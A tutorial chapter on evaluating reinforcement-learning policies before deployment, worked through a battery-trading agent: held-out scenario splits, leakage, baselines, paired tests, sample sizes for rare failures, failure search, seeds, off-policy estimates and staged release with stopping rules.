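Even with an accurate simulator and a correct reward, the mean return doesn't show how much returns vary from day to day, and rare bad days are the easiest to miss. Suppose policy A earns €60 every day, while policy B earns €70 on 99% of days and loses €930 on the other 1%. Both average €60 a day, and an accurate critic wouldn't distinguish them because it also predicts averages.

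The dangerous policy, B, may even score higher in validation. It has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 independent days without a failure, in which case it scores €70 and beats A. Over a year of daily trading, however, B will fail three or four times on average. An owner with plenty of money might not mind, since the gains on other days make up for the losses. But if a single €930 loss would bankrupt the owner, or if the failure is a fire instead of a bad trade, later profits can't make up for it.

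Reward clipping can hide the severity of a failure even when the failure occurs in the data. If the program limits every loss to €100 and B's bad day consists of one €930 loss, B appears to average €68.30. Training on clipped rewards would lead to choosing B over A.

Recorded scenarios may also leave out the conditions that cause the worst losses. In the reservoir study by Klicks and colleagues, the lowest electricity price in the training and validation years was €0.01 per megawatt-hour. In the later years it was −€500, meaning a seller would pay €500 for each megawatt-hour sold.

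## Designing an evaluation on held-out scenarios

If the price records contain no negative prices, no split of them will show what the agent does at −€500. It therefore makes sense to identify the conditions the agent will face and the decision that depends on the test before choosing scenarios.

### Start from the decision

An evaluation should answer a question specific enough to test. For example, the battery's owner could ask whether, over the next three months, this policy will earn at least €5 a day more after battery wear than the fixed rule that buys at 03:00 and sells at 18:00, without losing more than €200 on any day. This question defines the baseline, the score, the smallest difference worth detecting and what counts as a failure. The owner should also write down beforehand which results would lead to a release, because it is easy to find excuses for a bad result later.

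The test has to match how the agent will run. The price feed should have the same delay, the battery should have the same losses, and the policy should select actions the same way, either deterministically or by sampling. If the agent will keep learning after deployment, its policy will change within weeks, so the owner would have to test the whole learning process, including its settings. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) notes that a real system such as data-centre cooling may not allow anyone to try even a handful of settings, and it treats the choice of settings in such cases as an open question. Freezing the policy avoids the need to choose settings for learning on the live system.

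### Split by independent scenario

Each of the battery's scenarios is a day, so each day has to go entirely into one set. Holding out random transitions would leave the policy without a complete day to trade.

Neighboring days resemble each other too, since a cold spell can raise prices for a week. If the owner holds out 100 of the 400 days at random, about 94% of them will be next to a training day. If the owner instead holds out the last 100 days as two blocks of 50, only one held-out day is next to a training day. This split also matches deployment, where the agent trades on days after its training data.

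Similar days also carry less information. If the correlation between neighboring days is $r$ and fades steadily with distance, $n$ days are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, 50 days are worth about 17, and the standard error of the mean return rises from €5.70 to about €9.70. A simple remedy is to average the results over blocks of several days and treat each block as one data point.

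Chen and colleagues also split their battery data by date. The pandemic test period runs from New York's stay-at-home order to New York City's reopening, so the researchers couldn't adjust its limits to suit the results. Their main test used 20 two-week windows in each of the two test periods. The normal-market period lasts only 50 days, which leaves room for at most three windows that don't overlap. The researchers say they don't treat the overlapping windows as independent evidence.

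When records are short, splitting by date can leave most seasons untested. The last 50 of the owner's 400 days cover a single season, so a good result in winter is weak evidence of how the policy will perform in July. Holding out whole weeks spread over the year would cover every season, but it would no longer test whether the policy works on prices from after the training period. With several years of records, the owner could hold out a full year.

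### Keep the test days out of every choice

The test days are for one measurement at the end, so they mustn't influence training or any choice made along the way. Information about them can leak in several ways:

- **Normalisation.** Stable-Baselines3 recommends normalising the agent's observations. The mean and spread should come from the training days and then stay fixed. Suppose prices average €60 in training and €120 in the test. Statistics from the test days would move €120 to the middle of the range the policy knows, hiding the shift it would face in deployment.
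- **Forecasts.** A price forecaster trained on all 400 days has already learned from the test prices. Chen and colleagues built each forecast only from earlier prices and gave every forecast-based controller the same ones.
- **Related records.** Prices from a neighboring market may be near copies of the owner's. If the owner adds them to the training set, they should end on the same date as the other training data.
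- **Tuning.** Network size, reward weights and the fixed rule's trading hours are all choices, so the owner should make them on training or validation days.
- **Repeated looks.** An owner who runs the test, changes the agent and runs it again is using the test days for validation. The best score is then biased upwards, like a winning checkpoint's, and an unbiased result requires new days.

### Three groups of scenarios

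A single set of scenarios can't serve every purpose. Three groups, reported separately, cover most of what the owner needs to know.

**A representative sample** contains ordinary days in the proportions the owner expects in deployment. Only this group's average is a forecast of earnings.

**Deliberate shifts** each change one condition, for example by moving the evening peak later, delaying the price feed or making price differences smaller. The owner can apply each change to the same test days, so any difference in earnings comes from the change. The altered days show how sensitive the policy is to each change, but they don't count as additional independent days.

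**Rare severe cases** include extreme prices and equipment faults. For each case, the owner decides in advance what the agent must avoid, then records whether it passed or failed. The average return across these cases has little meaning because the owner chose how many of each to include.

Packer and colleagues used a similar division for their control tasks. Their random version drew physical parameters from a range meant to represent conditions with available training data, and their extreme version was meant to represent edge cases in deployment, with all the varied parameters outside the training range at once. That is a hard test, but it can't show which parameter caused a failure, so changing them one at a time is also useful.

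Pooling the groups would hide the differences between them. If the battery agent averages €58 on representative days, €30 on shifted days and −€100 on severe days, a pool with equal numbers of each averages −€4, which is not close to any group's average.

### Score what the reward omits

Validation can't reveal reward gaming if it uses the same flawed reward as training, so the test needs measures that training didn't optimise. For the battery, these include wear, the lowest daily profit, the 5th percentile of daily profit, and the number of times the agent selects an action the battery can't perform.

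Chen and colleagues found that profit can fall only slightly even when a policy makes many such requests. Their controller normally has two safety layers. One removes physically impossible actions before the policy chooses, and the other corrects any impossible request before it reaches the battery. Without the first layer, the policy made an impossible request in about a third of its decisions in the pandemic period, but profit fell only from $18.04 to $17.28 per two weeks. Without either layer, profit was $14.31, and the simulated battery exceeded its limit on how quickly power can change about 23 times per seed. Anyone who looked only at the first drop in profit would probably have missed how much the policy depended on the correction.

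When people score the outcomes, it helps if they don't know which policy they are watching. Ankile and colleagues ran blinded evaluations of their robot policies on 2,550 held-out episodes.

### Compare with a simple controller

A return means little without something to compare it with. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers for a battery at a commercial site with solar panels in Portugal. The site's electricity cost €0.09 to €0.20 per kilowatt-hour depending on the hour. A simple planner assumed that each day's demand and sunshine would match the previous day's. It saved €7,675 over the year compared with having no battery, which was 99.2% of what a planner with perfect knowledge of each day saved.

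With a SAC agent controlling the battery, the site's electricity cost €1,284 more than with no battery, even though the agent was tested on the same year of data it had trained on. The reward was the negative of the electricity bill, so it would have been negative for any controller. The bill was about €31,400 without a battery and about €32,700 with the agent, but a reward curve that rose and levelled off at about −€32,700 could have looked like successful training. The result covers one configuration of SAC, so it doesn't show that SAC can't do this job.

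The baselines used to diagnose a flat curve are also useful here: doing nothing, a competent rule or planner, and the best schedule in hindsight. *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the hindsight schedule for a trading battery and calls it an unattainable upper bound. The schedule is an upper bound only if it is optimized over the whole period at once. Hussain and colleagues solved each day separately, so their planner gave no value to energy saved for the next morning, and a controller that looked further ahead could in principle have beaten it.

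The simple controller also has to be a good one. In Chen and colleagues' study, a rule that bought and sold at price thresholds lost $245 per two weeks in the normal market, because it traded so often that wear cost more than the trades earned. PPO beat this rule by $276, but doing nothing would have beaten it by $245. Patterson and colleagues give a similar example from a lunar-landing task. A new agent looked much better than DQN when DQN used settings tuned for another task, but DQN improved greatly once they tuned it for lunar landing.

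### Run both on the same days

Much of the variation in daily profit comes from the day and not from the controller. Here are five days from an invented test:

| Day | Agent | Fixed rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €95 | €70 | €25 |
| 2 | €12 | €20 | −€8 |
| 3 | €60 | €52 | €8 |
| 4 | €118 | €93 | €25 |
| 5 | €35 | €30 | €5 |
| Mean | €64 | €53 | €11 |
| Standard deviation | €43.10 | €29.60 | €14.10 |

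If the agent and the rule had traded on different days, the standard error of the €11 difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{43.1^2 + 29.6^2}{5}} \approx 23.4$$

Because they traded on the same days, the owner can analyze the differences directly, and the standard error is $14.1/\sqrt{5} \approx 6.3$. Separate sets of days would need to be about 14 times as large to give the same precision.

In a simulator, pairing can fail without anyone noticing. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents whose networks differ in size. If one random seed controls the whole program, initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two agents face different starting states. Using separate seeds for the agent and the environment prevents this.

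### How many episodes the test needs

To estimate an average daily difference to within $\pm h$ at 95% confidence, the owner needs about $(1.96\,\sigma/h)^2$ independent days, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the daily difference. If $\sigma = €15$, estimating the average to within €2 takes about 216 days.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of €5, the owner needs about $(2.8 \times 15/5)^2 \approx 71$ paired days. If the controllers ran on separate days, each with a standard deviation of €40, the owner would need about 1,000 days per controller for the same chance.

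Rare failures need a different calculation. If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. After 300 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean three or four failures a year for a battery that trades daily. Showing that failures happen less than once a year takes about 1,100 clean days, or three years. A single failure in 300 episodes raises the bound to about 1.6%.

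The evaluation episodes have to be new, independent and typical of deployment, and the policy has to stay the same throughout. Three hundred failure-free training days don't qualify because they aren't new, and 300 runs of one day don't qualify because they aren't independent.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't protect against this problem. The policy described earlier earns €70 on 99% of days and loses €930 on the rest, so its true average is €60 a day. If 50 test days include no failure, every result is €70 and the standard deviation is zero, so the interval contains only €70.

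### Search for failures instead of waiting for them

In random testing, nearly all episodes cover situations the agent handles well. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how inefficient this can be with two kinds of actor-critic agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. They tested five trained agents in each task.

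The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule above, it would take about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training used. A developer who tested the agent for 10,000 episodes would most likely have seen no falls.

The researchers' solution uses the agent's own history, because earlier versions failed far more often:

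1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, the stage of training, the amount of exploration noise and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many starting conditions from the normal distribution and run the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

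Searching with the predictor found a failure after a median of 5 episodes in driving and 33 in the humanoid task, compared with about 1,000 and 110,000 for random testing. Training the predictor also takes time, so the total speedup was smaller, at 27 times for driving and 61 times for the humanoid task.

A simpler method reran every starting condition on which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one agent, which had learned to handle those starting conditions but could still fail from others.

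Finding a failure quickly doesn't show how common failures are. To estimate the rate, the owner has to correct for having looked in the worst places. Suppose days with extreme price spikes make up 2% of all days, and the owner tests 100 of them and 100 ordinary days. The agent fails on ten spike days and no ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 5%, but the estimate for deployment is

$$0.02 \times \frac{10}{100} + 0.98 \times \frac{0}{100} = 0.2\%$$

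Uesato and colleagues do the same with continuous conditions. They test risky starts more often and weight each failure by the start's normal probability divided by its probability in the test. They needed 15,000 humanoid episodes to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The battery example also shows the weak point of this approach. Even with no failures on 100 ordinary days, the failure rate on such days could be 3%, which would make the overall rate about 15 times the estimate. If the predictor wrongly rates some situations as safe, the test will rarely include them and will often underestimate the risk. The predictor also relies on the final agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of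 testing.

More recent work with real robots supports the idea that failures cluster. For one of the policies that Ankile and colleagues studied, 95% of failures came from 25% of the starting positions. The policy succeeded 86% of the time overall, so it failed about half the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. Their method, Mulligan, returns to positions where the policy failed and uses the remaining episodes for positions far from any tried before. Mulligan collects training data, so the team measures progress on newly drawn positions. The battery's owner should likewise test on newly drawn days, because once the agent has trained on a failure, passing that case again is little evidence of how it will perform on other days.

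### One trained policy or a training method

An owner who deploys one frozen policy needs to test only that policy, but on many scenarios, because the results of other seeds don't change what it will earn. A researcher who claims that PPO suits batteries better than SAC and an owner who plans to retrain every month are both judging a training method, so for them each training run is one data point. Patterson and colleagues compare the difference between evaluating a policy and evaluating a training method to the difference between studying one rat and studying its subspecies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed an anecdote.

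Adding seeds can't make up for too few scenarios. Suppose the true returns of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of €8, and the owner tests five of them on the same 50 days. The seeds contribute a standard error of $8/\sqrt{5} \approx €3.60$ to the average. The choice of days contributes €5.70, and all five policies share that error, so the combined standard error is about €6.70. Training 20 seeds would lower it only to about €5.90.

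Too few seeds can be just as misleading. In Chen and colleagues' pandemic test, PPO's results varied so much across five seeds that the 95% interval around their average is about ±$12.80. PPO earned $4.89 less than the planner, so we can't tell from this test which would do better on average over many training runs.

The usual formulas for confidence intervals can also fail when a few runs do very badly. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a small navigation task in which this happened in about 5% of runs. A sample of ten runs includes none of these bad runs about 60% of the time. In their ten-run sample, the average was too high and the variation too low, and four of the confidence intervals they calculated did not contain the true average. About 30 runs were enough to estimate the average well.

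People often confuse confidence intervals with tolerance intervals. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks as you add runs. A tolerance interval covers, say, 90% of individual runs, so it doesn't shrink to zero. An owner who will train once and deploy the result should care more about the tolerance interval.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is the standard reference for comparing algorithms across many tasks. It reports results from training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, whereas earlier papers had mostly reported three or five runs. Scores from so few runs varied enough to rank algorithms in the wrong order. The median over games, the common summary, needed 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty became small.

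They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the uncertainty they use a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the new sample.
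3. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

These intervals were reliable with ten runs per task, but too narrow with three.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for the battery. Suppose eight training runs earn €58, €60, €61, €62, €63, €64, €65 and −€200 a day. The mean is €29, but the interquartile mean is €61.50 because it drops the disastrous run. Patterson and colleagues saw such rare disasters in nearly every environment they tested DQN on, and they object to discarding them. They agree that the interquartile mean makes sense for its original purpose, averaging across many tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the result. For a single task, reporting the mean and listing the failed runs is better.

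### Estimating returns from logs

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an older policy to estimate what a new one would earn. The battery's owner hardly needs it, because one small battery doesn't move prices and a simulator can replay any recorded day with different actions. It is more useful when actions change what happens next and there is no good simulator, such as when a large fleet of batteries affects the market.

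The basic method is importance sampling, the reweighting of old episodes described earlier. An episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{24} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

These products soon become extreme. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability every hour, and the new one chooses one of them with probability 0.7. The average squared ratio is 1.16 per hour, or about 35 over 24 hours. Roughly speaking, 300 recorded days then give only as much information as 300/35, or about nine, days run under the new policy. If the new policy chooses that action with probability 0.9, the average squared ratio over 24 hours is about 140,000, and the records are practically useless.

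More records don't help if the old policy never took the actions the new one would take. The fixed rule always waits at noon, so its logs contain no evidence about selling then. The method also needs the old policy's action probabilities. If a human operator made the decisions using information missing from the log, the estimate can be biased as well as noisy.

The main alternative is to train a critic on the logs to predict the new policy's return, as in the fitted Q-evaluation described earlier. This reduces the noise but brings back the critic's errors. Estimates from logs can help discard bad candidates, but they are weak grounds for a full release.

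### Release in stages

Some errors appear only in use. A staged release limits what they cost, and it collects the independent episodes that the records couldn't provide.

In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the agent receives live data and the owner records its decisions, but the fixed rule keeps control. The owner needs to simulate the battery's charge under the agent's decisions, because the real battery's charge follows the rule's trades. Shadow mode can reveal late prices, missing data and software faults, but not how the real battery or the market responds to the agent's trades, so the next stage gives the agent a small share of the capacity.

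The policy should stay frozen within each stage. Ankile and colleagues retrain their robots only between rounds, so all the results from a round come from the same policy. During data collection, an operator watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong, and with this help 98% of those episodes succeeded. That figure measures the robot and the operator together, so the team also runs separate episodes without any help. Anyone who supervises a new agent should also count interventions, so that the operator's skill isn't mistaken for the agent's.

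Each stage also needs a rule for stopping, and a controller to fall back on.

### A complete plan for the battery agent

Before running the test, the owner writes down the criteria the agent must meet. After subtracting battery wear, which costs €25 per full charge and discharge, the agent must earn at least €5 a day more than the fixed rule, and the 95% interval for the difference must be above zero. It must never exceed the battery's limits or lose more than €200 on any day, including the severe ones.

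**2. The owner splits the records.** Days 1 to 300 are for training, 301 to 350 for validation and 351 to 400 for the test. The normalisation statistics and the rule's trading hours come from the first 300 days. The owner runs training with five seeds, uses the validation days to choose one checkpoint, and freezes it.

**3. The representative test runs once.** The agent and the rule trade the same 50 days. Before wear, the agent makes €60 a day using 1.1 full cycles, and the rule makes €46 a day using one. After wear, the agent keeps €32.50 a day and the rule keeps €21, so the agent is ahead by €11.50 a day.

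Because neighboring days can be similar, the owner averages the difference within each of ten five-day blocks. The block averages have a standard deviation of €8, so the standard error is $8/\sqrt{10} \approx €2.50$. With ten blocks, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, which gives a range from about €5.80 to €17.20. The agent meets both profit criteria.

**4. Apply the shifts.** The owner reruns the same 50 days with one change at a time. These are the profits per day after wear:

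| Condition | Agent | Fixed rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | €32.50 | €21 | €11.50 |
| Evening peak two hours later | €9 | −€3 | €12 |
| Price differences halved | €7 | −€2 | €9 |
| Price feed one hour late | €19 | €21 | −€2 |

The rule trades by the clock, so the late feed doesn't affect it, but the delay removes the agent's advantage. The owner decides to switch to the rule whenever the feed is late.

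**5. Severe cases.** The owner builds 40 days: ten with prices down to −€500, ten with price spikes, ten with a six-hour feed outage and ten with a feed stuck on one value. The agent fails the test because, on three of the ten days with negative prices, it sells at about −€500 and loses more than €200.

The owner adds a hard limit outside the policy that blocks any sale below €0, then tests the agent on ten new days with negative prices, which it passes. None of the 50 test days had a negative price, so the limit would have changed nothing on those days, and the result from step 3 is still valid.

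**6. Search for other failures.** The owner builds a price generator from the training days and runs 3,000 random days without a loss above €200. That puts the failure rate below about 0.1%, but only for days like those the generator produces. The owner then uses failures of earlier checkpoints to pick out the 200 riskiest of 20,000 further days, and finds no such loss there either. The only evidence on real prices is still the 50 clean days, which are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%.

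**7. Release over 90 days.** The agent spends 14 days in shadow mode, then controls 10% of the battery for 30 days and 50% for 46 days, while the rule controls the rest. At 10%, a mistake that would cost €500 at full size costs €50.

**8. Monitoring the difference.** Every evening, the owner calculates what the rule would have earned with the agent's share of the battery, subtracts that from what the agent earned, and scales the difference up to the full battery. The agent stops if the average difference over 30 days falls below −€5, or if it loses more than €200 in a day, also scaled to the full battery. The 30-day average has a standard error of about €3.30. If the true advantage is still €11.50, the average would have to fall five standard errors below it to cause a false alarm. If the agent has become €10 a day worse than the rule, any given 30-day average has about a 94% chance of triggering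 the stop.

**9. Second decision.** If nothing goes wrong, the 76 days of real trading and the 50 test days make 126 clean days, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to about 2.4%. Lowering it to 1% would take another 174 clean days with the same policy. The test and the release together cover less than five months, so the owner keeps the stopping rules in place through the first summer and runs a new test on new days whenever the policy changes.
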